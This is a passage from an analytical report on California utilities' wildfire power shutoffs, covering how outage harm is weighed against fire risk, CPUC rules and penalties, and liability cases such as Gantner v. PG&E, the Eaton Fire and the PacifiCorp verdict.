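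The inferred weight also depends on how the analyst measures fire risk. *Impacts of Risk Metrics for Wildfire-Driven Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Cheng and Zhao, 2026) compares a map of fire potential with an index proportional to the electricity that simulated fires would leave undelivered. There is no fixed conversion between the two scales. The weight also depends on the form of objective the analyst assumes. If a utility capped fire risk, as Piansky and colleagues did, but the analyst assumed a weighted sum, the inferred weight could change from storm to storm even though the policy stayed the same.

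A rule to cut power when winds exceed 50 miles per hour explains the decisions on Oak and Pine as well as any weight does. Inverse optimization would still return a range for *w*, which would look like a trade-off even if nobody at the utility had compared homes with customer minutes.

How a forecast is displayed can also affect choices. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people made mock shutoff decisions. They were more cautious when a chart showed a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true value than when it showed a 50 percent range. The 95 percent range is wider and so more likely to cross the shutoff threshold, which means an officer's choices could change with the chart while their values stayed the same.

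Analysts also cannot assume that one set of weights applies to the whole record. PG&E's criteria in Khan and colleagues' data included limits on live plant moisture, while its 2026 criteria use a greenness index. The data may also mix different scales. One group's average ignition probability is about 170 times another's, but its catastrophic fire score is only about half as high, although PG&E calculates the score from that probability. Descriptions of the decision process can change later too. *SCE’s 2025 Amended PSPS Post-Event Reports* revised flowcharts to correct where wind limits, equipment condition and fire consequences enter Southern California Edison's decisions.

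Vilgalys avoided some of these problems by including circuits whose customers received no warning and letting the effect of weather differ by company and year. But his results don't include an estimate of fire damage, so they cannot give the weight on a community's losses. Liability also complicates this, because a company that expects to pay for a fire but not for an outage may choose a shutoff to protect its own finances.

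### A perfect copy would repeat past mistakes

A model that copied every past decision would also copy those based on bad forecasts, missing medical data or a failure to weigh harm. Adding more history could make this worse. Vilgalys counts 2,379 PG&E circuit shutoffs from 2018 to 2021, including 1,458 in 2019, and the regulator later found that the utilities had failed to weigh the harms properly that year.

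A model that copies an optimizer's plans, like the one in *Data-Driven Power System Optimal Decision Making Strategy under Wildfire Events* (2022), also inherits any omissions in the optimizer's objective.

A model trained on past shutoff decisions can make new errors in unfamiliar conditions, in addition to those it inherits. Khan and colleagues trained a version of their model without the windiest, driest and fastest-spreading cases, then tested it on those cases. It was 74.7 percent accurate, but only 23 percent of the cancellations it predicted were real, so most of its errors were predictions that power would stay on in the most dangerous weather. Places can be unfamiliar too. Baustin (2025) reported in *California's blackout dilemma* that Lake Hughes in Los Angeles County had its first shutoff in August 2025.

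### Better uses for the records

The records are more useful for finding decisions that need an explanation. An auditor could look for two circuits with similar fire danger and customer numbers where the utility cut power to only one. Khan and colleagues recommend auditing the group with mixed outcomes. They also point to 85 shutoffs with low ignition probabilities, where vulnerable equipment or poor access for emergency crews may have influenced the decision. If so, a decision aid should include those factors.

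Imitation also suits forecasting which warned customers will lose power. In July 2026, PG&E warned 7,790 customers and later sent cancellations to about a third of them. Reliable probabilities could help PG&E decide where to deliver batteries first. Khan and colleagues' model is not ready for this, because its calibrated probabilities had an average squared error of 0.102, about the same as the error from giving every circuit an 89 percent chance of a shutoff.

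Other researchers have used the records to study the outages themselves. *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) grouped circuit records into events and studied how the events vary in size, which could help utilities plan for unusually large ones. *De-energization as maladaptation* found that some shutoffs from October 2021 to September 2024 coincided with temperatures of at least 32°C. Such work can improve estimates of outage harm without assuming that past decisions were right.

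All of these uses depend on accurate records. SDG&E (2026) found an outage missing from its report on the January 2025 shutoffs and an incorrect count of Medical Baseline customers for one circuit.

### Asking people what they value

Researchers can ask people about their values directly through surveys and interviews. Gorman and Callaway (2024), in *Do notifications affect households’ willingness to pay to avoid power outages?*, surveyed 2,120 California households in the winter of 2021–22. Respondents gave the monthly fee they would pay for a year to avoid two 40-hour outages during fire season. Gorman and Callaway randomly assigned respondents to expect no notice, one day's notice or seven days' notice.

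The answers implied a value of $10 to $14 per kilowatt-hour, several times the $3 that Warner and colleagues used for households. At an average use of 0.8 kilowatts, a day without power would cost $192 to $269. This is close to SCE's $250 for financial loss but far below its total of about $4,160 per customer. The amounts were 10 to 20 percent lower with advance notice, but the difference could have been chance. Wealthier households offered somewhat less, although people with more money are usually expected to pay more.

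The survey has limits as a source of weights. Respondents did not have to pay the fee. Only 2.75 percent of the people sampled for its random panel took part, so the researchers added volunteers from an online panel and adjusted the results. The questions also covered only the outage, so Gorman and Callaway's figures cannot show how much fire risk Californians would accept to keep the power on, and no survey appears to have measured that.

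A survey of officials and residents could ask about the trade-off itself. It might describe a circuit with 1,000 customers, a 24-hour shutoff and a possible fire that would destroy 100 homes, then ask how likely the fire must be to justify cutting power. The break-even rule then turns the answer into a weight:

*w* = customer minutes lost / (chance of a fire × homes destroyed)

An official who answered 0.4 percent would be valuing a home at 3.6 million customer minutes, and a resident who answered 0.1 percent at 14.4 million. People find such small probabilities hard to judge, so the survey should vary the numbers and the display. If someone gives the same answer for 1,000 and 10,000 customers, the interviewer can point out that the second answer values a home at ten times as many minutes and ask whether they meant it.

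The answers can then be checked against past decisions. The official's 3.6 million fits the decisions on both Oak and Pine. The resident's 14.4 million does not, because at that weight the utility should have cut power to Pine as well.

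## Who has the authority to set the weights?

The utilities set the weights for shutoffs. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires them to weigh the harm of each outage against the fire risk but lets them choose the values. In 2021, it found that the three largest utilities had mostly failed to weigh outage harm in late 2019, and it barred them from recovering revenue lost during shutoffs until they improve. For long-term safety spending, the CPUC does require utilities to put dollar values on lives and lost power.

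### The legal duty to weigh harms

California law requires every utility to promote the "safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of its customers, its employees and the public. Southern California Edison (SCE) relied on this duty in October 2003, when it cut power to about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours because bark beetles had killed many of the trees there. SCE started the shutoff program on its own initiative and obtained approval later, according to the CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021).

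When the CPUC refused San Diego's plan in 2009, it listed 15 areas of concern, including failed phones and sewage pumps, dark traffic signals and fires from generators. It also stated "a strong presumption that power should remain on for public safety reasons." Taken literally, this means a benefit only slightly larger than the harm would not justify a shutoff, but the CPUC did not specify how much larger the benefit must be.

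In January 2012, the CPUC told all investor-owned electric utilities to apply for permission, with a cost-benefit analysis, before making shutoffs part of a fire-prevention plan. But it had already accepted that a utility needs no permission to cut power when public safety requires it. Utilities have relied on that authority, so the CPUC mainly judges shutoffs afterwards.

Later rules added detail to the duty:

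- **April 2012:** San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) may use a shutoff only as a last resort and must report all the factors behind each one.
- **July 2018:** Resolution ESRB-8 extends these rules to the other investor-owned utilities. They must also report when they warn the public and then leave the power on.
- **May 2019:** The first statewide guidelines require a utility to justify choosing a shutoff over other measures and to explain how it determined that the benefit outweighed the risks to the public.
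- **May 2020:** Reports must describe the "quantitative and qualitative factors" behind starting, continuing or ending a shutoff.
- **June 2021:** Utilities must give local governments a list of critical facilities on request, a change that counties had sought, according to CSAC's *CPUC Issues Decision on PSPS Mitigation for Utilities* (2021).

State legislators also acted in September 2018. They required utilities' wildfire plans to include shutoff procedures that consider the effects on public safety.

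The last-resort standard and the duty to weigh harms are separate tests. In the earlier four-circuit example, cutting power to Canyon satisfies the duty to weigh harms because the expected fire loss it avoids is greater than the outage harm it causes. It still fails the last-resort standard if fast-trip settings would prevent most of that loss without a shutoff.

Whether a shutoff meets the last-resort standard also depends on how far back one looks. SDG&E told the CPUC that most alternatives to a shutoff are long-term work to strengthen its lines. The company cannot do that work on the night of a storm, but a shutoff may be the only option left because the company did not do it years earlier. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance argued that reviewers should consider whether a utility had done enough to avoid needing a shutoff.

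### What the CPUC found about late 2019

The CPUC's investigation covered 13 shutoffs, five by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), six by SCE and two by SDG&E. Its safety staff reported first, in April 2020, and found no comprehensive list of public safety risks in any company's reports. But according to RCRC, an association of rural counties, the staff did not judge whether the decisions to cut power were reasonable, and said that doing so would take a far more extensive inquiry.

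The utilities argued that they had too little time to prepare because the CPUC had issued its guidelines only months before the fire season. They also said they had weighed the risks. PG&E suggested that the problem was only the quality of its reports. SCE pointed to its work with county emergency offices and called the other parties' accusations "meritless." SDG&E said it had balanced the chance of a fire against customers' inconvenience and hardship.

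The most persuasive evidence against the companies came from TURN, a consumer group, which used its right to demand documents to ask how they had determined that the benefits outweighed the risks. TURN concluded that PG&E and SDG&E had done no cost-benefit analysis and had no supporting documents or workpapers. A group of community power suppliers added that PG&E reported how many customers would lose power, including those on Medical Baseline, but did not estimate what would happen to them.

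The CPUC's consumer advocates gave a slightly more favorable account of SDG&E, which had sent them a detailed description of its criteria when they asked. But a company can have detailed criteria for fire danger without estimating the harm of an outage.

The CPUC rejected the argument about time, because it had told utilities as early as 2009 to weigh these harms. It found that all three companies had largely failed to identify the risks of an outage, including obvious ones to schoolchildren and people who depend on electricity for medical needs, and had failed to weigh those risks before cutting power. It called these failures "grossly deficient and even non-existent" and ruled that the companies had broken their legal duty to promote safety. It said that better weighing might have led to fewer or more targeted shutoffs.

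The evidence was weaker on the last-resort standard. PG&E described its alternatives in detail in only one report, and SCE claimed, without meaningful explanation, to have exhausted every other option. The CPUC concluded from the missing explanations that the companies had not done the analysis. An officer could have considered alternatives without writing them down, but then nobody outside the company could check the reasoning.

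The CPUC ordered the utilities to quantify the harm of each shutoff in future reports and to explain their risk models, their thresholds and how they weighed the harms. It did not specify how much weight to give a death or an hour without power.

### What the revenue order costs a utility

When California utilities sell less electricity, they can normally raise later rates to recover the lost revenue, so customers would pay for electricity they could not use during a shutoff. The CPUC barred the three companies from recovering this money for shutoffs after June 2021, which leaves the loss with their shareholders. It chose this remedy over fines to give the companies a continuing incentive, though it separately penalized PG&E $106 million for breaking the shutoff guidelines in autumn 2019. The CPUC cannot award customers damages for lost wages, property or injuries.

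The utilities and consumer groups then disagreed about how much revenue to count. The utilities proposed counting only revenue from local distribution. Another dispute concerned the revenue lost in 2019, which the utilities estimated at about $14.6 million, or less than $7 for each time a customer account lost power. An administrative law judge first proposed barring them from recovering that money too. In May 2023, the CPUC (2023) published two new drafts. The judge's would have postponed the question, while Commissioner John Reynolds's would have closed the case without a refund, because the 2021 order covered only future shutoffs. The commissioners adopted Reynolds's draft that June, according to Stoel Rives' *Regulatory Update for July 5, 2023* (2023), a law firm's summary.

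The adopted method estimates how much electricity each affected customer would have used, based on the seven days before and after the shutoff. It then subtracts actual use and multiplies the difference by nearly all CPUC-regulated charges that vary with use. It excludes any revenue the utility might have earned by selling power on the wholesale market.

These are the results for SCE, from the CPUC's *Decision Approving Southern California Edison Company's 2022 Energy Resource Recovery Account* (2025), a proposed decision, and a later CPUC proposal for 2023:

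| Year | Customers who lost power | Average outage | Revenue SCE must give up | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15,773 | 7.1 hours | $14,547 | $0.92 |
| 2023 | 35,278 | 10.4 hours | $70,811 | $2.01 |

The 2023 outages totaled about 22 million customer minutes. At the $2.50 a minute implied by SCE's own risk calculation, they did $55 million of harm, nearly 800 times what its shareholders would lose. A loss this small is unlikely to change a decision about a fire that could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

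PG&E's shutoffs affected more than 2 million customers in 2019, 653,000 in 2020 and 80,400 in 2021, Courthouse News reported. But most of that decline came before the order.

The order lasts until a utility "demonstrates improvements" in how it identifies, weighs and reports public harm, but the order does not define how much improvement is enough. The 2025 proposal still describes the ban on recovering lost revenue as applying every year.

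The order also does not cover outages from fast-trip settings. The CPUC's consumer advocates tried to have SCE count these outages, but a judge ruled in February 2024 that they were outside the case. A utility that replaces shutoffs with fast-trip settings avoids this cost even if its customers still lose power. In August 2026, the CPUC required the three companies to report shutoffs and fast-trip outages separately and to give more detail on how outages affect vulnerable people, according to RCRC's *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026). It declined to make the companies identify fixes for circuits with chronic outages.

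### From chosen weights to dollar values

The CPUC has separate rules for rate cases, in which it decides how much utilities may spend and charge. Its risk framework governs the safety spending that utilities propose in these cases.

Under the version the CPUC adopted in 2018, each utility built a multi-attribute value function (MAVF) and chose its own weights and ranges, but safety had to carry at least 40 percent of the weight. A commissioner quoted in PreventionWeb's *CPUC Commissioner* said that utilities also had to use data instead of expert judgment where they could, and to describe their inputs and calculations clearly.

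This left utilities considerable freedom to decide how much weight each harm received relative to the others. It also produced scores with no natural unit. Suppose a $10 million project lowers a utility's risk score by 5 points. The CPUC could compare the project's points per dollar with another project's, but could not tell whether either was worth its cost. If the benefit were instead measured in dollars, and the project prevented $20 million of harm, the CPUC could see that the benefit was twice the cost.

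In 2022, the CPUC replaced the MAVF in rate cases with the dollar-based cost-benefit approach. The default value for a death is the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, adjusted for California. The default value for lost power comes from the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, the survey-based tool that SDG&E uses. A company may propose other values if it justifies them. The CPUC took much of the choice away from the utilities, but the default weights now depend on a federal agency's judgments and customers' answers to outage surveys.

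The framework does not specify how much extra weight a rare disaster should get. Since 2024, utilities have been allowed to use a scaling function that gives large losses more than proportional weight, but they must also show the results without it.

In the CPUC's *Evaluation Report on Sempra's 2025 RAMP* (2025), the regulator's staff reviewed risk filings by SDG&E and its sister gas company, both owned by Sempra. The staff found that the filings generally complied with the framework but asked for a clearer account of how the companies used risk-averse scaling. They also asked which discount rate (the rate that converts future benefits into today's money) the companies had used to choose projects.

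The staff raised a more basic problem with how SDG&E chose its wildfire projects. The framework requires utilities to group equipment with similar risk and calculate the benefits and costs for each group. SDG&E did so, but told reviewers that the results did not necessarily determine its spending on stronger lines, which it decided section by section. The staff noted that the framework does not explicitly require a company to follow the group rankings. A company can therefore publish approved values and still choose projects some other way. The staff asked SDG&E to show how each section it chose related to the published results, or to explain any differences.

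### Do those values bind shutoff decisions?

The dollar values apply to investment plans, and the orders described above don't require utilities to use them when deciding whether to cut power. SCE's July 2026 shutoff calculations still used MAVF weights, more than three years after the CPUC dropped them for rate cases.

The same company can therefore value an outage one way when it asks for money to bury a line and another way when it shuts that line off. With a high value in the first case and a low one in the second, it could justify an expensive project to avoid shutoffs while also shutting off power frequently until the project was finished. Using the same values for both decisions would prevent this, and any difference should then come from the circumstances, such as how much warning customers received or how long the outage lasted.

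The CPUC could require this in its new proceeding on the risk framework, which it opened on April 30, 2026, according to Energy Central's *New Rulemakings at the CPUC*. Its main proceeding on shutoffs closed in December 2024, but utilities still follow the guidelines from it. For example, PG&E's *2026 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan* (2026) follows the June 2021 rules.

### Who should choose?

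**Utility officers** know the condition of each line, which is an argument for letting them set the weights. They may have only a few hours to decide whether to cut power, but a company or regulator can set the weights months earlier. Officers also have a conflict of interest, since their company may have to pay for a fire while its customers bear most of the harm from an outage. In 2008, for example, SDG&E submitted a shutoff plan and asked to be exempt from liability for damage that the shutoffs caused, but the CPUC refused.

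The CPUC has authority over all the investor-owned utilities, can demand their documents, and hears from opposing experts in public. It can also overrule the utilities on safety. In July 2026, it rejected their proposal and ordered broader limits on disconnecting customers with unpaid bills during dangerous heat (Lazo, 2026, *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state*).

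The main weakness of having the CPUC approve the weights is that the process is slow. SDG&E's first risk filing under the 2022 cost-benefit approach came in 2025 and covers spending from 2028 to 2031. The CPUC might also be reluctant to criticize a shutoff that followed weights it had approved.

**Legislators** have the strongest democratic claim to decide how to trade one group's safety against another's. State law already calls reliable electric service "of utmost importance" and treats catastrophic wildfire as an urgent threat, but it does not specify how much reliability to give up to reduce wildfire risk. Lawmakers tend to act after disasters. They passed major wildfire laws in 2018 and 2019, after the fires of the preceding years, and weights set soon after a fire could give too little importance to outages. Legislators are better placed to set firm protections, such as requiring utilities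 to confirm backup power for people on life support, than to choose the weight on each minute of outage.

**Local governments** know which roads people would use to evacuate, which wells need power and which care homes have no generator. They also have to help residents during an outage. In the 2019 case, a group of local governments argued that utilities should not have needed an order to learn such things about the places they serve. But because fires cross county lines, a county that controlled its own weights could keep its power on and leave towns downwind at greater risk of fire. It could also demand shutoffs in a neighboring county, where residents would suffer the outage.

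**Residents and disability advocates** know about harms that don't appear in a utility's data. A petition from Disability Rights Advocates led to the first rules on warning customers. The CPUC can order payment for groups that take part in its cases, and in May 2026 a commissioner proposed such a payment for the Center for Accessible Technology's work on the shutoff rules (*Decision Granting Compensation to Center for Accessible Technology*, 2026).

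However, taking part does not give such groups control over the result. In 2024, the same center asked the CPUC to hold SCE accountable for "substantial failures" to warn customers, and the CPUC denied the request. If advocates set the weights, they would also need to represent people in the path of a fire, some of whom are disabled themselves and may need more time to escape. A panel drawn from both groups would have a better claim to speak for those affected than either group alone.

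**Model vendors** have technical expertise and can apply the same methods to several utilities. They already influence the balance between fire risk and outage harm through choices that look technical, such as how a fire model treats embers or counts threatened buildings. But they have no public mandate, and the utilities are their customers. A vendor should estimate how many homes a fire would destroy, and someone the public can hold responsible should decide how to weigh those homes against hours without power.

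In the best arrangement, legislators would set the firm protections, and the CPUC would set the values for deaths, buildings and lost power after hearing from residents, local governments and the utilities. Utilities would estimate the chance and size of a fire, and their officers would make the final decision to shut off power. Decisions would be as fast as they are now, but the utilities, which have the clearest conflict of interest, would no longer choose the values.

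### What proper authorization would require

California already has parts of such a system:

| Requirement | What exists | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | SCE publishes its weights and ranges | Every exchange rate in dollars, for every company |
| Reasons | Utilities must explain their models, thresholds and weighing | The evidence for each value and the alternatives considered |
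| Route of appeal | Local residents and others may comment within 15 days of receiving a post-event report | A chance to challenge the weights before fire season |
| Dated revisions | Each report describes the method used for that shutoff | Advance notice of changes, with their effect on past cases |
| A named person | PG&E's officer in charge decides, and a senior officer signs the report | A written reason for each departure from the approved weights |

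An appeal cannot take place while the wind is rising, so the CPUC would need to settle disputes about the weights before fire season. After a shutoff, people could still challenge whether the company had applied the weights correctly.

A notice of revision should show how the change would affect shutoff decisions. If SCE raised the value it assigns to a minute without power from $2.50 to $5, the ratio for the Clarinet circuit in July 2026 would fall from 21 to about 12, and the chance of ignition needed to justify a shutoff there would rise from 4.7 percent to about 8.4 percent. Residents could understand and dispute those figures more easily than a change in the range of an MAVF.

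A learned decision aid needs the same treatment whenever the company retrains it, because retraining can change the recommendations even if nobody changes the weights in the objective. The company could run the old and new versions on the same past storms and publish the circuits where their recommendations differ. The CPUC's 2021 order already requires utilities to explain the risk models behind a shutoff, and its wording does not exempt machine learning.

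The officer in charge must be free to depart from the aid's recommendation, since a live report of a falling tree may matter more than a forecast. The officer should state in writing whether they disagreed with the estimated odds or with the weights. Judging the odds is part of the officer's job. An officer who thinks the approved weights are wrong may still have to act that night, but should then have to defend the choice to the CPUC, which could decide whether to change the weights.

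## How do lawsuits and penalties change the balance?

A California utility whose line starts a fire can owe billions of dollars, even if it was careful. A utility that cuts power loses a few dollars of revenue per customer and may pay a penalty if it handles the shutoff badly. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore usually cut power at a much lower fire risk than is best for everyone. Insurance, the state wildfire fund and public anger over outages weaken this incentive. No study appears to have measured how strongly the incentive affects real shutoffs.

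### What a utility owes for a fire

California's constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes or damages for public use. California courts apply the same rule, called inverse condemnation, to investor-owned utilities. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) explains that a utility can be liable for all the property its equipment burns, even if it was not negligent. The usual justification is that everyone benefits from power lines, so customers should share the cost of the damage through their rates.

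However, the CPUC decides whether a company may raise its rates to cover that cost. In 2017, it refused to let SDG&E recover $379 million from the 2007 fires, because it found that the company had managed its lines imprudently.

Under inverse condemnation, a company owes property owners for a fire its line starts, even if an officer correctly judged that an outage would do more harm than the small risk of fire. People who sue over injuries or deaths generally have to prove negligence, and leaving a line on in dangerous wind can be evidence of it.

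Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. The Camp Fire began when a live wire broke free from a 99-year-old PG&E tower, according to *How wildfire litigation became big business in America* (Dickie, 2026). PG&E had warned customers of a possible shutoff that week but left the power on. In 2020, it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The fine was about $3.5 million, but claims from this and earlier fires had already driven the company into bankruptcy.

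Legislators created the wildfire fund in 2019 to prevent more bankruptcies. Utilities' shareholders and customers pay into it. Insurance normally pays roughly the first $1 billion in claims, and the fund covers claims beyond that. The CPUC then judges whether the company acted prudently, meaning as a reasonable utility would have with the information it had at the time. The company repays nothing if it did; otherwise its shareholders must reimburse the fund, but only up to 20 percent of the equity they have invested in the grid.

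For Southern California Edison (SCE), that cap is $4.3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026). The cap does not apply if the fund runs out of money or if the company willfully disregarded safety.

### What a utility owes for a shutoff

Customers who lose money in a shutoff are unlikely to recover it from the utility. PG&E's Electric Rule 14, part of its terms of service, covers power cuts that are necessary for public safety in the company's "sole opinion," and PG&E argues that the rule protects it from liability for those cuts. The CPUC can't award damages, but it can impose penalties and has stopped the utilities from recovering revenue lost in shutoffs.

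The largest penalty followed PG&E's three shutoffs of October 2019. An administrative law judge set it at $106 million in May 2021, and the CPUC adopted that amount in September. Poirier (2021), in *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company*, calculated it as follows:

| Violation | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, first shutoff | 22,000 customers × $600 | $13.2 million |
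| No warning, later shutoffs | 28,000 customers × $3,000 | $84.0 million |
| No warning to Medical Baseline customers, first shutoff | 600 × $2,000 | $1.2 million |
| No warning to Medical Baseline customers, later shutoffs | 520 × $10,000 | $5.2 million |
| Failed website, wrong maps and inaccessible data for local officials | Mostly per day or per government affected | $1.4 million |
| Sales lost to customers who got no warning | About $3.23 per customer per day | $1.0 million |

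The penalty rates were higher for the later shutoffs because PG&E already knew that its warnings were not reaching everyone. The whole penalty was for how PG&E carried out the shutoffs, not for the decision to cut power.

The CPUC penalized PG&E $106 million for the three shutoffs but subtracted $86 million in bill credits, which it noted PG&E had already given customers after the governor demanded them. That left $20 million to pay. The full $106 million was only about 0.6 percent of PG&E's authorized revenue for 2019. Customers lost power about 1.85 million times in the three shutoffs, so the full penalty comes to about $57 for each time a customer lost power.

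The consumer advocates at the CPUC had asked for $166 million, based partly on customers' losses. PG&E had argued for no penalty, saying utilities "should not be penalized for failing to achieve perfection."

A penalty of this kind gives a utility a strong reason to warn people but hardly any reason to keep their power on. Because a missed warning can cost $3,000 and a text message costs almost nothing, the utility also has a reason to warn many customers whose power will probably stay on.

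### Gantner v. PG&E

In 2019, Anthony Gantner sued PG&E on behalf of the residents and businesses that lost power that autumn. He sought $2.5 billion for harms including spoiled food, lost business and homes without running water. That is about $1,350 for each time a customer lost power in October.

In his *Opening Brief* (2022), Gantner argued that PG&E's neglect of its grid had made the shutoffs inevitable. On this view, a company that lets its lines decay until they are too dangerous to use in high wind should pay for the outages that follow. Gantner did not claim that the shutoffs were unnecessary or broke the CPUC's rules.

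Section 2106 of state law lets people sue a utility for unlawful acts, but section 1759 stops most courts from interfering with the CPUC's work. A bankruptcy court dismissed the case under section 1759, and a federal district court agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then asked the California Supreme Court how to interpret the law.

All seven justices ruled against Gantner in November 2023. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, Liu (2023) explained that section 1759 bars a suit if the CPUC has authority over the subject, the CPUC has used that authority, and the suit would interfere with it. The two sides disagreed only about the third condition, which the court found was met.

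One of the court's concerns was how damages claims over shutoffs would affect future decisions. The CPUC wants a utility to compare the public safety benefits and harms of a shutoff, but a utility that could owe billions for cutting power might consider its own liability instead. The court also thought these claims could push companies to spend more on maintenance than the CPUC had allowed for in their rates.

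The court's other reason was that a jury would have to decide why the shutoffs happened and whether PG&E could have avoided them, which would duplicate the CPUC's review. In that review, the CPUC looks mainly at conditions when the utility cut the power, whereas Gantner wanted a jury to examine decades of maintenance. The justices compared the case to an earlier one about drinking water, in which they had allowed claims only over water that failed to meet official standards.

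SCE and SDG&E filed a brief supporting PG&E, and a former CPUC president, Loretta Lynch, supported Gantner. Gantner objected that barring the suit would give utilities "a free pass for their own negligence." The court replied that customers could complain to the CPUC. It acknowledged that some might never receive compensation, but said this was a matter for the legislature.

The court's concern about liability applies to only one side of the decision. A utility that may owe billions for a fire already has a financial reason to cut power, so making it pay for outages could offset that incentive. But a jury might award far more than the harm the outage caused, and a utility that fears such an award might leave a dangerous line on.

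The court left open narrower suits claiming that a utility negligently broke the CPUC's rules in deciding on a shutoff or carrying it out. It also did not decide whether PG&E's Rule 14 is a valid defense. The Ninth Circuit then upheld the dismissal in *Anthony Gantner v. PG&E Corporation*.

### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire of January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses near Pasadena. In August 2026, the Los Angeles County Fire Department concluded that the fire began with electrical arcs on a Southern California Edison transmission tower that had been out of service since 1971. Lawyers for the victims say a surge on a nearby live line created a magnetic field that briefly put current back into the idle line.

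SCE had left transmission lines in the canyon on, and has said the wind did not reach its threshold for shutting them off. Complaints filed soon after the fire alleged that SCE should have shut them off after the weather service's warnings. If the victims' account of the surge is right, switching off the live line would have prevented the fire, even though the line that sparked was not in use. SCE has since changed its criteria for such lines.

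The first trial concerns inverse condemnation, so its outcome will not depend on that decision. Insurers asked Judge Laura Seigle to hold SCE liable without a trial. She tentatively refused in August, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026), and later made the refusal final. In October she rejected SCE's argument that a line idle for so long is no longer public infrastructure and so falls outside the rule. A jury will hear the issue in a trial set for late January 2027.

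The decision to leave the power on may matter more when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) judges whether Southern California Edison (SCE) acted prudently. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called that judgment the key issue for shareholders. SCE's share price dropped in October 2026 on allegations of willful misconduct, because such misconduct could remove the cap on what shareholders owe.

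The federal government filed its own suit against SCE in September 2025, seeking more than $40 million for firefighting and damage to national forest land and alleging that SCE failed to maintain its equipment properly. SCE has meanwhile urged victims to use its compensation program instead of suing. Stone (2026) reported in *What Eaton Fire survivors need to know* that survivors were weighing SCE's offers in November 2026 as the deadlines for joining the program and for suing approached.

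### The Oregon verdict against PacifiCorp

The Oregon litigation deals much more directly with a failure to cut power. PacifiCorp left its lines on during a windstorm over the Labor Day weekend of 2020, when fires burned across the state. In 2023, a jury found the company grossly negligent for this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Berkshire Utility Presses Wildfire Appeal With Billions at Stake* (2026). AP reported that top fire officials had warned the company and that the jury decided it should pay punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant, on top of other damages. PacifiCorp denies that it was negligent.

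About 170 people then won more than $1 billion, or roughly $6 million each, in further trials over their individual losses, according to figures in OPB's *Wildfire survivors ask Oregon Supreme Court to take on PacifiCorp case* (2026).

In April 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the verdict against PacifiCorp because the trial judge had told jurors they could "assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all class members." The case covers four fires, each more than 100 miles from the others. The appeals court held that evidence about the cause of one fire might not apply to the victims of another, as Wilson Elser's *2020 Labor Day Wildfire Verdict Against PacifiCorp Reversed* explains. The reversal was not based on a finding that leaving the power on was reasonable.

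The Oregon Supreme Court heard arguments on November 3. The case involves $2.2 billion for about 2,000 people (Ehrlich, *Dispute over $2.2 billion to thousands of wildfire survivors*, 2026). Later that month, the court widened its review to ask whether victims of separate fires should have sued as one class (Focal News, *Oregon Supreme Court Widens Review of PacifiCorp Wildfire Class Action*, 2026).

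PacifiCorp may still win in court, but other utilities can already see the risk. PacifiCorp's owner, Berkshire Hathaway, has estimated that the company's wildfire liability could reach tens of billions of dollars (Claims Journal, 2026).

### The company's threshold and society's

A company minimizing its own costs would apply the earlier break-even rule but count only what it pays, so it gains from cutting power when:

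*p* > (its cost from the outage) / (its cost from the fire)

Take an invented circuit with 1,000 customers, where a day without power does $4 million of harm and a fire would do $400 million. The company loses $3.23 in sales per customer. If it also pays penalties at the 2019 rate of $57, its cost per customer is about $60:

| Who pays for what | Outage cost | Fire cost | Cut power if the chance of a fire exceeds |
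|---|---|---|---|
| Society: all the harm | $4 million | $400 million | 1 in 100 |
| Company: the whole fire, lost sales only | $3,230 | $400 million | 1 in 124,000 |
| Company: the whole fire, lost sales and penalties | $60,000 | $400 million | 1 in 6,700 |
| Company: as above, but insurance pays 90% of the fire | $60,000 | $40 million | 1 in 670 |
| Company: as above, but insurance pays 99% of the fire | $60,000 | $4 million | 1 in 67 |
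| Company: the whole fire, lost sales, penalties and damages at Gantner's rate | $1.41 million | $400 million | 1 in 280 |

If the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, the expected fire loss is $400,000, a tenth of the harm from the outage, so leaving the line on is better for society. A company that pays for the whole fire would shut the line off, because it would avoid an expected loss of $400,000 at a cost to itself of $60,000.

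The company's threshold matches society's only if it pays the same share of the fire loss as of the outage harm. At $60,000, it pays 1.5 percent of the outage harm, so it would also have to pay 1.5 percent of the fire loss. It cuts power too readily if it pays more than that, and leaves dangerous lines on if it pays less, as in the row with 99 percent insurance.

Whether the company shuts off power too readily also depends on how much harm an outage does. If a day without power does only $250 of harm per customer, SCE's figure for financial loss, society's threshold for a shutoff falls to 1 in 1,600. The company still shuts off power too readily if it pays for all the fire damage, but not if insurance covers 90 percent.

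### What pushes the other way?

Political pressure has cost PG&E far more than lost revenue has, because most of what it paid was bill credits that the governor demanded in 2019. Regulators can also impose new rules or scrutinize a company's next request to raise rates more closely, which could cost it more than any single penalty.

The wildfire fund reduces what the largest fires cost SCE. Suppose a fire on the same circuit would do $20 billion of damage and SCE thinks it has an even chance of being judged imprudent. Not counting insurance premiums and other costs, SCE would expect to pay half of $4.3 billion, or about 11 percent of the loss. Its threshold for cutting power would be about 1 in 36,000, compared with 1 in 5,000 for society. In this case the fund weakens SCE's incentive to cut power too readily but doesn't remove it.

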